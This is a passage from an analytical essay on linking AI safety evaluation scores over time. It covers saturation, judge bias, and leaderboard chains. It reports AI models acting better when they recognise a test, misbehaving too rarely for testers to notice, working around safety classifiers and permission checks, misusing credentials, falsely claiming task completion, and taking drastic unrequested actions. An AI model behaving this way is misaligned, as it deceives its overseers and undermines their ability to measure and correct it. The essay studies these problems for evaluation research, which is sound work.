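Leaderboards also link old models to new ones through chains of comparisons. Arena stops showing some old models to voters, for example when a newer version is available. A retired model's position relative to a new one then depends on the models that have faced both, or on longer chains. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* policy states that reweighting keeps scores unbiased however often each model is sampled. Reweighting corrects for uneven numbers of battles, but if voters' tastes have changed since a model retired, its old votes in effect come from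 a different judge.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* gives an example of such a change. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. The new votes involved longer and harder prompts, and had two biases. Voters favoured the model on the left, and a model had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry formula, in the form

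L(i, j) = βᵢ − βⱼ + γx

Here x indicates whether the biasing condition applies, and γ is its estimated effect. Arena also planned to add similar votes going back to March and warned that scores might shift slightly. The extra terms can remove the two known biases, but the strengths now also reflect a harder mix of prompts.

### When can a developer rely on a chain?

Often the best option is to avoid the chain and have the judge compare the new target's responses directly with the old target's. This works if the prompts haven't changed and the developer has kept the old responses, and it takes no more judging than comparing either target with a reference. If there are only a few models, the judge can compare every pair.

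A chain is useful when old responses are missing for some of the targets, or when there are too many pairs to compare. It needs one judge and the same prompts throughout, with each pair judged in both orders. Several references should overlap between editions, and none should win or lose nearly every comparison. The WildBench figures suggest an error of around three points under conditions like these, plus sampling error that grows with the length of the chain.

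The developer should also test the chain on a pair it can compare directly. In the first example, the chain predicted that T would beat R2 on 37% of prompts. With 500 prompts per comparison, the standard error of the difference between the predicted and observed log-odds is about 0.17, so the observed win rate would have to reach about 45% before the difference was clearly more than chance. One successful check rules out only large errors. A developer that needs more precision has to use more prompts or check several pairs.

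A chain of comparisons is unreliable if it passes through a single reference model that is much stronger or weaker than the targets, or if the judge or the prompts changed at the same time as the reference. More comparisons of the same kind won't fix either problem. If the judge or the prompts changed, the developer first has to rejudge old responses or run old models on the new prompts.

Nearly all this evidence concerns general response quality, because AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, WildBench and Chatbot Arena mostly measure which response is better overall. None of these studies tests a chain of win rates for honesty, sabotage or another alignment trait. Feuer and colleagues come closest, because safety was one of their five criteria. But most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so a judge's safety ratings on prompts like theirs may largely reflect its overall judgment of the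 response. Chaining those ratings could give a consistent scale that mostly measures general quality.

Arena's new alignment leaderboard, the Alignment Index, doesn't fill this gap. Arena introduced it in its *Product Changelog* in October 2026, and it measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion in real agent sessions. A developer can report how often each of these specific failures occurs without using a reference model. Comparisons may be more sensitive for traits that vary by degree, such as evasiveness, but the developer would first have to check whether log-odds add up for that trait and that judge.

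## What do ceiling and floor effects do to comparisons over time?

A reference model that loses nearly every comparison gives little information about the targets, and whole evaluations also become less informative as models improve. Developers want their models to pass almost every safety test, but once most models do, the scores no longer show which model is safest or whether the newest is better than the one before it.

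### Information from a single prompt

As noted earlier, an item gives the most information about a model that passes it about half the time. In the simplest IRT model, where all items discriminate equally well, the information from one item is p(1 − p), where p is the target's probability of passing it. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the target's level θ is

SE(θ) = 1 / √[Σ p(1 − p)].

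The table applies this to a test of 500 equally difficult prompts.

| Pass rate | Information per prompt | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.15 |
| 98% | 0.020 | 0.32 |
| 99.8% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

Suppose a model passes 50% of 500 prompts and its successor passes 60%. The gap in log-odds is 0.41, or about 3.2 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. On 500 easier prompts, the same gap in log-odds would appear as 97% against 98%, which is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. The developer would need about 5,000 of the easier prompts to see the improvement as clearly as with the 500 harder ones.

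A perfect score gives no finite estimate of θ. The formula gives a pass probability of exactly 1 only if θ is infinite, so for a model that passes everything, a higher θ always fits better. Software handles this with a correction, such as adding half a pass and half a failure. With that correction, the log-odds are ln(300.5 / 0.5) = 6.4 for 300 passes out of 300 and 7.1 for 600 out of 600, so the second model looks safer only because it was tested on more items.

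### How common is saturation in safety tests?

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined results for 81 models on HELM Safety, a suite of five benchmarks from Stanford. Four of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of these (SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest), the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. Only the fourth, HarmBench, with an average of 67%, still separated the models well.

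HELM Safety reports a single average over its datasets, which hides saturation in individual datasets. In an average of five equally weighted datasets, a model that gains 20 points on HarmBench and nothing elsewhere gains only 4 points overall. As datasets saturate, their weights stay the same, but fewer of them account for the differences between models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes this problem for capability benchmarks. It measures how informative a benchmark is by the standard deviation of scores among models from about the same time, and notes that the set of informative benchmarks keeps changing, which complicates comparisons over the years.

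The largest count of saturated benchmarks mostly concerns capabilities. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and classed 29 as highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. Their list includes few safety-related tests, chiefly AIR-Bench and TruthfulQA, and they rate TruthfulQA as only moderately saturated. Their index is

S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. If the gap is small compared with the error, S is close to 1.

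The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n. MATH-500, a mathematics test with 500 questions, is therefore treated as if it had about 22. Its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92, or "very high". With all 500 questions counted, the same formula gives about 0.14, or "low". Akhtar and colleagues report that this change leaves the order of the benchmarks much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of them stay in the same category. The index seems more useful for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many have saturated.

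The distinction between saturation and stagnation is useful for safety tests too. In both cases, the top models are too close to tell apart, but a test is saturated only if their scores are also near the ceiling. Anthropic's September card has an example of each in its election tests. On 300 single harmful requests, Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless response 99.67% of the time, and four comparison models did so every time. In longer conversations, the five models behaved appropriately in 88 to 93% of cases, with margins of error of 4 to 6 points. More conversations might separate the models on the second test, but the first needs harder requests or far more of them.

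### A threshold near the ceiling

The influence-campaign test in the same card shows how quickly a ceiling can become a problem. The helpful-only models ran two simulated campaigns, one to suppress voting and one to increase political polarisation, and received scores out of 32. The scores are medians of eight attempts at the highest difficulty.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
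|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 gained 5.5 and 5 points over its predecessor and has only 2.5 and 3.5 points left to gain. If the next model improved as much, its scores could not reflect the full improvement.

A score near the ceiling shows that the model can do at least roughly what the hardest simulated campaign requires, but not how much more it can do. Saturation is therefore no reason to assume that Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's other reason for calling the result inconclusive is that the people were simulated. This reason is stronger, because the threshold depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and keep their changed beliefs.

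### Rare failures

On most alignment dimensions, lower scores are better, so the problem appears at the floor. The mathematics is the same as at the ceiling, but small differences in rates can matter more. Over a million conversations in which a model could misbehave, one with a 1% failure rate would fail about 10,000 times, and one with a 0.01% rate about 100 times. A test with a few hundred prompts may find no failures in either model.

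If a model fails at a true rate r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. A model with no failures in 300 trials could therefore still have a failure rate of about 1%.

On the election test, this limit applies to each of the four models with perfect scores. Mythos 5.1 scored 99.67%, which corresponds to one failure in 300 and a limit of about 1.6%. A single failure could easily be chance, so the results don't show that Mythos 5.1 is worse than those four.

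Larger samples help, but slowly. In another test, Anthropic told models to take a harmless action 1% of the time, to see whether they could misbehave too rarely for testers to notice. When the models had to find their own source of randomness, none took the action in 4,000 samples, which puts the rate below about 0.075%. According to the card, a model that acts even more rarely than it intends is harder to catch with a test of fixed size.

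The behavioural audit, with about 4,100 sessions per target, has the same limit. If a behaviour occurs in one session in 10,000, the audit has a 66% chance of containing no example of it. The developer would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of sessions could characterise some behaviours well, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural testing.

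A clean record on old scenarios may also fail to carry over to new ones. Anthropic used a classifier to look for training episodes in which models searched for or used credentials they shouldn't have. In a fixed set of older training environments, it flagged less than 0.01% of each model's episodes, and none of Mythos 5.1's. Across Mythos 5.1's full training mix, which included newer environments, it flagged 0.43% of episodes, counting attempts that the model abandoned. The older environments could not have shown whether recent models were getting better or worse, because all of the models were already at the floor. But the newer environments don't allow a comparison with models that never trained in them.

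Near the floor, false alarms can also outnumber real cases. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of sessions, and the judge catches every case but wrongly flags 0.5% of clean sessions. The reported rate is about 0.6%, and about five-sixths of the flagged sessions are false alarms.

### What does a very low average measure?

The mix of scenarios affects every average, but near the bottom of the scale, how far the average sits above the minimum depends almost entirely on the few scenarios that still elicit misbehaviour. Suppose a model scores 6 on 20 of 2,000 scenarios and 1, the lowest score, on the rest. Its average is 1.05. If the developer replaces ten of the 20 with scenarios that elicit no misbehaviour, the average falls to 1.025, and half of the measured misbehaviour disappears. Replacing ten of the other 1,980 in the same way would not change the average. The average can also change by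 chance. If many scenarios each elicit the behaviour only occasionally, the next run might easily produce 15 or 25 cases instead of 20.

The average also combines how often a model misbehaves with how badly. A model that scores 2 in 200 of the 2,000 sessions and 1 in the rest averages 1.1. So does a model that scores 9 in 25 sessions and 1 in the rest. The first often gives slight help with something it should refuse, while the second occasionally gives serious help. A developer would want to respond to these problems very differently.

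Anthropic describes a floor effect when comparing Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, to Mythos 5.1. It explains that at such low scores, categories such as cooperation with misuse largely measure how willing a model is to give slight help, not how serious that help is. Fable 5.1 sometimes falls back to an older model that is more willing to help but less capable, so a slightly worse score doesn't necessarily mean more danger.

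A fall in the average score can mean different things at different points on the scale. A fall from 4 to 3 may reflect a reduction in serious misbehaviour, while a fall from 1.2 to 1.1 may reflect fewer minor lapses. Plotting ten years of averages on one line would treat these as the same kind of progress. Publishing the share of sessions above a high score, such as 7, alongside the average would keep serious cases visible.

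### Why linking can't recover the lost differences

No conversion formula can restore differences that the scores don't contain, which is also the problem with a judge that gives nearly every transcript the same score. If two models score 100% on the old test, the developer can learn which is safer only by running both on a harder one.

Scores that are close to the ceiling but not identical make the slope of a link unreliable. Suppose several models have true pass rates around 98% on an old test of 500 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Sampling error of about 0.6 points raises the observed standard deviation to about 0.74. On a harder test, the same models have a standard deviation of 8 points, with negligible error.

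| Method | Points on the new test per point on the old test |
|---|---|
| True relationship | 8 / 0.4 = 20 |
| Linear equating, from observed standard deviations | 8 / 0.74 ≈ 11 |
| Regression of new scores on old scores | ≈ 6 |

Linear equating and regression both treat part of the sampling error in the old scores as real differences between models, so both make the slope too small. An improvement of half a point on the old test corresponds to 10 points on the new one, but linear equating would convert it to about 5 and regression to about 3. These are the values to expect when many models link the two tests, and the conversions would be less certain with only five or six.

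Adding weaker models widens the range of scores and makes the estimated slope more stable. But the relationship between percentages usually curves near the ceiling, so a slope fitted mainly to weak models may be wrong for strong ones. Converting the percentages to log-odds reduces the curvature but makes the errors much larger for the strongest models.

### Adding harder scenarios before the old ones saturate

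The most direct remedy is to add harder scenarios and keep the old ones alongside them for at least one edition. This is easiest while some available models still fail some of the old scenarios, because fixed-parameter calibration can place the new scenarios on the old scale only if some models have informative results on both sets. If every available model passes all the old scenarios, those results can't show how much harder the new ones are, so the developer would have to bring back older, less safe models, if it still has them.

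Harder scenarios take time and money to write and check, and *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) argues that this makes it difficult for benchmark updates to keep up with the leading models. Regular updates also don't guarantee useful differences between those models' scores. LiveBench, a capability benchmark that is updated regularly, has one of the highest values on Akhtar and colleagues' index, 0.99, because its top five models were within about one point of each other. Those models scored around 79%, so the high value reflects stagnation rather than a ceiling effect.

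One example is the safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. Artificial Analysis plans to use more sophisticated attacks in later versions. The index also rewards answering harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise come top. Having to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones makes the ceiling harder to reach. Later versions will still need an anchor to connect their scores to those from the first.

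### Choosing prompts adaptively

Adaptive testing avoids wasting prompts that a model is almost certain to pass, and in the experiments described earlier, it helped most when the test was short. It needs a calibrated set of prompts, including some hard enough for the strongest models. For rare misbehaviour, a good model may not fail any scenario close to half the time.

An auditor that keeps changing its approach until the target fails is adaptive in a looser sense. The developer could report how many attempts it took to make each model fail, which would still distinguish between models that all pass the first attempt. However, this number would depend on the auditor's skill, so results from different auditors would not be on the same scale.

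### Getting more from each transcript

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of yes-or-no outcomes, which record little about each response. A finer rubric can separate a model that refuses cleanly from one that refuses but gives away a useful detail.

Graded scores give analysts more to estimate than pass/fail scores. HELM Safety's two judges score responses on a five-point rubric, but Stewart and colleagues counted only a perfect score from both judges as a pass. A statistical model of the graded scores would have needed extra thresholds for every item, estimated from the same 81 evaluated models. More levels also make it easier for a judge to score inconsistently, and they don't help if all the responses really are equally good.

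The best evidence that saturated tests still contain useful information comes from capability evaluations. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* selected tasks that the three best models from one half-year had all solved. It then used newer models' correct solutions to these tasks to predict how well those models would do on harder ones. A language model that compared pairs of solutions made the best predictions for 16 newer models, with a mean squared error of 0.26, 5.3 times lower than the baseline's. Scoring each solution separately gave an error of 1.01 and was not significantly better than the baseline.

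The factor of 5.3 comes from a comparison with a weak baseline, which assumed no progress by giving every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models. A simple trend line might have done better. In mathematics and science, the method did no better than the baseline in four of the ten periods tested, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Hiding the models' reasoning increased the error in three of the four subjects, which is a problem for outsiders because companies often don't show that reasoning. The method might reveal differences in alignment between models that all behave well, but the study did not test this.

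### Reporting bounds instead of ranks

The easiest remedy is to stop ranking models that the test can't separate. Anthropic's election table puts the best scores in bold, with a note that this ignores the margin of error. The table could instead give an upper limit for each model's failure rate, which would be 1% for models with perfect scores and 1.6% for Mythos 5.1. It would no longer show a winner, but readers could see how little the test can distinguish between the models.

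A saturated test is still worth running. It can serve as a coarse filter even when it no longer ranks models reliably (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). For example, if a new model got worse and failed 2% of the time, a 300-prompt test would have a 99.8% chance of producing at least one failure.

The upper bound on a failure rate falls as the number of trials rises. A developer that finds no failures in 300 trials one year and none in 4,000 the next can lower its bound from 1% to 0.075%, although the model may not have changed. Repeated runs of the same prompts also provide less information than runs of new prompts. Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests runs 61 prompts ten times each. If a model never failed in those 610 runs, the simple formula would give a bound of 0.5%, but the model could still fail on up to about 5% of all such requests. Reports therefore need to give the number of trials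 and the number of distinct scenarios alongside each bound.

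## Does a linked score still measure the same thing?

A bound on a failure rate is useful only if the test counts the failures that matter. Linked editions must also measure the same construct, or underlying trait, and a good statistical fit doesn't prove that they do. A developer could fit an accurate conversion between a test of honesty and a test of politeness if the available models happened to rank in the same order on both. That conversion would give wrong scores for a model that was polite but dishonest.

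### Consistent judges can be wrong

A reliable judge isn't necessarily valid, as its scores may not reflect the construct. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on general benchmarks and found two that were highly reliable but strongly biased. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, yet it chose the response in one position in the prompt about 69% of the time, instead of the 50% expected without bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a similar but smaller bias.

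Judging every pair in both orders mostly cancels this bias, but other consistent errors are harder to remove. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that was supposed to count false claims but counted any statement incompatible with the facts, even when a model was only reporting another model's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the error when scored in the same way, so a better judge or a panel would not have fixed it. The error was also related to the condition under test, so it biased the comparison instead of just adding noise. In an alignment audit, a judge like this could penalise a model for being more open about other agents' errors, and rescoring old transcripts would show no drift.

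Judges may also be stable because they miss real differences. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges ignore irrelevant changes and how well they respond to changes in the quality they are supposed to judge. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first measure scored only 0.319 on the second.

A judge that is valid for one construct may not be valid for another. In Norman and colleagues' results, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness. Neither benchmark covers alignment, so a developer has to check its judge against human labels for the behaviour being evaluated.

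### When the target recognises the test

Even a valid judge can only score the behaviour in the transcript, and a target that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of sessions that they take to be real and 2% of sessions that they recognise as tests. The older model recognises 20% of the sessions and the newer one 60%. Their measured failure rates are

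older: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%

newer: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%

The newer model seems to fail over a third less often, although the two would behave identically in real use. The usual anchors don't reveal this. Rerunning the older model gives 8.4% again, and rescoring the transcripts changes nothing because the judge scored them all correctly.

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model showed signs of verbalised evaluation awareness in about 6% of audit transcripts, significantly more than earlier models. Most of these transcripts came from the most extreme scenarios. In one involving overt fraud, the model's reasoning included the phrase "a simulated environment for an AI agent evaluation". Anthropic described the behavioural effects so far as modest but said the trend deserved close observation. However, the card's awareness experiments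 measure how well Sonnet 5 can tell tests from real use, not how much its behaviour changes when it recognises a test.

Because only 6% of transcripts contained verbalised awareness, it could have lowered the average by at most 0.06 × 9 = 0.54 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and only if all of them would otherwise have received the worst score. The true effect is probably much smaller, but the extreme scenarios that the model recognises may well be among the few that still determine an average near the bottom of the scale.

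This limit doesn't cover unspoken awareness, and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did not always verbalise its awareness. The company looked for unspoken awareness in Sonnet 5 by comparing the model's internal activity with patterns associated with being tested or monitored. It also checked by asking the model, after each transcript, how likely it was that the session had been synthetic.

Both methods were best at separating fully simulated audits from real coding sessions, but their results differed on the more realistic audits. The internal measure couldn't distinguish audits derived from real sessions from the sessions themselves. The follow-up question did better on those, but couldn't distinguish invented scenarios in a real coding environment from real use. Sonnet 5 was about as aware as Mythos 5 by the internal measure, but less aware by its own ratings. A developer adjusting scores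 for awareness would therefore get a different correction from each method.

Excluding the transcripts that show awareness doesn't solve the problem either. If a model recognises mainly the extreme scenarios, excluding those transcripts gives it an easier test than a less aware model gets.

### Making the test more realistic

Making the test harder to recognise, the obvious remedy, also changes the test. Petri is Anthropic's open-source tool for automated audits, and *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced two changes to make its audits more realistic. A classifier checks each of the auditor's turns and flags any that seem implausible for rewriting. The developers also revised the scenario descriptions to add background detail and make opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious.

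Together, the two measures reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The new descriptions alone reduced it by 21.7%, and the classifier alone by 37.2%. Misaligned behaviour stayed about as common in most targets, but several took less unprompted initiative (surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had requested). After reading the transcripts, the developers concluded that some targets had probably missed or ignored the opportunities for such actions, which now appeared later and among more routine material.

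Suppose a target notices an opportunity to misbehave in 90% of sessions and takes it in 20% of those, for an overall rate of 18%. If a more realistic version of the test reduces noticing to 60%, the overall rate falls to 12%, even though the target is just as willing to misbehave. The developer can separate the two effects by having the judge record whether the target noticed the opportunity. But models also overlook opportunities in real use, so the lower rate isn't simply an error, and the two versions measure slightly different things.

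Later work shows that more realism can raise one model's score and lower another's. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft four versions of each action and revise each twice. A second copy of the target criticised the drafts and chose the one that looked most like real use.

In the realism test, the target was given pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and picked the more realistic one in each pair. A target that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit transcript 50% of the time.

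| Target | Audit chosen as more realistic, before | After | Score for concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Higher |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Higher |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Higher |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Lower |

No constant shift can convert the old scores of all four models into the new ones. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, when it found evidence of wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and couldn't reach a human. The new, realistic audits never produced that combination. Sonnet 4.6 had refused harmful requests when the auditor stated the harm openly, but it went along with them once they were part of routine work. The new audits mostly measured compliance with subtle requests, while the old ones included more tests of how models react to a crisis.

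The method also makes the test depend on the target, because a copy of the target criticises the auditor's drafts. GPT-5.5 took the scenario's purpose into account only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. As a result, the score for how closely audits of GPT-5.5 followed their scenarios fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a small experiment with ten scenarios, using Opus 4.8 as the critic instead restored most of the lost adherence. Developers comparing models should probably use the same critic for all of them, even if this makes the audits less convincing to some targets.

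Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran targets inside the software that coding agents normally use. With this change, Sonnet 4.6 judged 21% of audits more realistic, up from 9%, but each of the other four targets judged at most 3% more realistic. Verbalised awareness hardly changed.

Unrealistic tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite Gram, an audit framework for Gemini agents, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero. Because both changed, the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from realism. But it does mean developers can't assume a more realistic test will always find more misbehaviour.

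Sometimes a developer can't run both versions of a test on the same models. Anthropic changed the auditor before testing Sonnet 5 and believed the new one made the audits deeper and more realistic. It warned that the results were not comparable with those for Mythos 5, which was unavailable for retesting, and left out that comparison. This was the right decision, because converting the scores would have required assuming how the new auditor would change Mythos 5's results.

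### When the definition of good behaviour changes

Developers also revise what they count as good behaviour. Suppose a developer's policy lets a model promote a product without revealing that it was told to, and the developer later revises the policy to count this as deception. A judge that applies the new policy should give transcripts of this behaviour worse scores than before. Subtracting the difference as judge drift would in effect restore the old policy.

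The developer can separate drift from revision by scoring the same stored transcripts while changing the judge and the policy one at a time. The figures here are invented.

| Judge | Policy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 2.0 |
| New | Old | 2.3 |
| New | New | 3.0 |

In this example, 0.3 points come from the new judge and 0.7 from the new policy. The split may depend on the order of the changes, because the old judge might have applied the new policy differently. Scoring the transcripts with the old judge and the new policy would show whether the order matters.

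The developer can then score old and new models under both policies. Scores under the new policy show which model is better by current standards, and scores under the old one show whether behaviour has improved by the earlier standard. An old model may do badly under the new policy simply because its developer trained it to follow the old one. Users still need to know about the low score, but it isn't evidence that the training failed.

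The Sonnet 5 audit had two overall measures of misalignment that could help show whether a linked score still measures the same thing. The judge scored one using a rubric written independently of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and the other using its own knowledge of the constitution. A revision of the constitution should affect only the second measure. But a newer judge may have learned a newer version of the constitution, so replacing the judge could also change the standard, even with the same prompt. Including the full text of a dated constitution in the prompt would reduce this risk.

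A dispute over the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows how hard it can be to agree on whether a standard has changed. The dispute was about a threshold for the ability to help develop novel chemical or biological weapons, not an alignment score. Anthropic had replaced the threshold in May 2026, in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks.

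| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significantly helps threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Can take the place of scarce, world-leading specialists |
| Potential damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

In the card, Anthropic called this a clarification of its original intent and argued that its earlier reasons for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross, that the change weakens the policy and that "clarification" is a poor description. In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) wrote that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold. Anthropic had described the version 3.1 changes there as not significantly affecting the policy's substance, but it did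 not say the same of version 3.3.

Mowshowitz seems right that this was a revision, but calling the new threshold "strictly harder" is an overstatement. The new threshold requires more help from the model but less potential damage. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing a specialist might cross only the old threshold. One that replaces a specialist, but only for weapons on the scale of COVID-19, might cross only the new one. A verdict on one threshold therefore can't be converted into a verdict on the other.

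Even if every model below the old threshold is also below the new one, as Anthropic's reply holds, a later model could be below the new threshold and above the old one. Opus 4.8 is probably below both, because Anthropic had placed Claude Mythos Preview below the old threshold and judged Opus 4.8 to be less capable overall, although Opus 4.8 scored higher on two of the automated biological measures. This conclusion depends on the comparison with Mythos Preview, not on the new wording.

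### One alignment scale or several?

One reason to use a single scale is that people deciding whether to release or use a model want an overall answer. There is also some evidence that different kinds of good behaviour go together. Sonnet 5 scored better than Sonnet 4.6 and somewhat worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 on both overall measures and on many of the separate misuse measures. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same judge scored the same transcripts on every measure, and its overall assessment of a transcript may have influenced all the scores.

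A single model can also do better on some behaviours and worse on others. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have completed a task. Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more discouraging and moralising, and the same change in training perhaps caused both differences.

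Tests of the same broad trait can also disagree. MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Sonnet 5 lied in 3.1% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 6.1%, even though Opus 4.8 did better in the audit overall. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent models, even though it improved on Mythos 5 in the audit. A single factor could not explain the results on the eight safety benchmarks discussed earlier.

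A developer can still publish an overall figure without claiming that it measures a single trait. A consumer price index combines the prices of bread and rent using published weights, and nobody assumes that one underlying cause moves both. An alignment index could work in the same way, but the ranking would depend on the weights. Suppose lower scores are better and two models have these results:

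| | Misuse | Dishonesty | Equal weights | Dishonesty weighted 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Model K | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.75 | 1.88 |

K is better with equal weights, but J is better when dishonesty counts for more. If the developer publishes the weights, keeps them fixed and links each component separately, readers can see why the index has changed. A judge's single score for overall misalignment hides these weights, which may change whenever the judge does.

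The evidence currently favours separate scales for different kinds of behaviour, with an index as an optional summary. But it covers few models, often from a single developer, so better data could still support a common scale, at least for some groups of behaviours.

### Evidence that would support a common scale

One test is to fit the conversion between two editions separately for Claude, GPT and Gemini models and compare the results, much as exam boards check population invariance. If the conversions differed by more than their linking errors, the editions would be measuring partly different things. Ahlqvist and colleagues found opposite shifts for one GPT model and one Gemini model, which is a warning sign, but the difference could be peculiar to one model rather than shared by its family. A developer would need several models from each company to tell which.

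If the editions share a scale, the same behaviours should also rise and fall together in both. To check this factor structure, the developer would again need dozens of models and should score each behaviour in a separate judge call. If one call covered every behaviour, the judge's general impression could affect all the scores and create a common factor by itself. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared judges with human labels of evaluation awareness on 65 transcripts and found that judges that scored one dimension at a time agreed with people better than judges that scored all of them together.

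Neither test shows whether the scores reflect how models behave in real use. Two editions could have the same factors, and the same links in every family, while all the models behaved differently outside the test than in it. Evidence that audit scores predict behaviour in deployment therefore matters most.

This is hard to check for serious misbehaviour, which is rare. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, among other problems, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If one model misbehaved in 1 of every 10,000 completions and another in 2, the developer would need about 235,000 completions from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The models would also have to be doing similar work. Anthropic said Sonnet 5 had too little internal use for monitoring to be as informative as usual.

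More common behaviours, such as overrefusal and sycophancy, are easier to check. Anthropic noted that some feedback from Sonnet 5's pilot users did not match its measured trends, though it saw no meaningful contradiction. A developer could use the audit to predict each behaviour's rate before release, then publish the observed rate afterwards. After several releases, readers could tell whether a half-point improvement in the audit usually meant fewer problems for users.

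Replaying real conversations could make these predictions more accurate. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe deployment simulation, in which a new model continues real conversations after the developer has removed identifying details. Models then show evaluation awareness at rates close to those in real traffic. Another method, LURE, replays real agent sessions and adds a test prompt at the end. Both methods need suitable records, and Anthropic points out that some high-stakes situations may have no real transcripts. In those situations, developers still have to use invented scenarios, with little real behaviour to check the scores against.

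## Is it enough to rerun older models, and what would a linked series require?

A developer can avoid many of these difficulties by rerunning its older models in each new edition and comparing only the scores from that edition. All the models then have the same scenarios, auditor, judge and policy, so nobody has to convert scores. Reruns also fit what developers usually mean by progress. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it "scored better on a set of evals someone built", which requires scores for both models on the same set.

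### Reruns in Anthropic's system cards

The table lists the older models Anthropic named when it summarised five of its audits in 2026, starting with the June card for Mythos 5. For Opus 5.5, Franzen mentions only "recent Claude models".

| Date | New model | Older models named | Result for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Roughly level |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 | Better than Sonnet 4.6, somewhat worse than the others |
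| 24 July | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 | Better on a variety of measures |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than the others |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | Recent Claude models | Better on nearly every measure |

The editions overlap, so readers can often rank two models from different rows. Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5 in July, and Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 in June, so Opus 5 probably behaves better than Sonnet 4.6. This isn't certain, because the July result covers only some of the audit's measures.

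The size of the improvement is harder to work out because the audit changed between editions. The number of scenarios nearly doubled between April and September. The judge almost certainly changed too, since the September edition used Mythos 5, which wasn't released until June. But Anthropic has scores for Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 from both the July and September editions. If all three moved by about the same amount, adding a constant would be a reasonable way to convert scores between those two editions. Anthropic therefore already collects much of the data needed to link editions.

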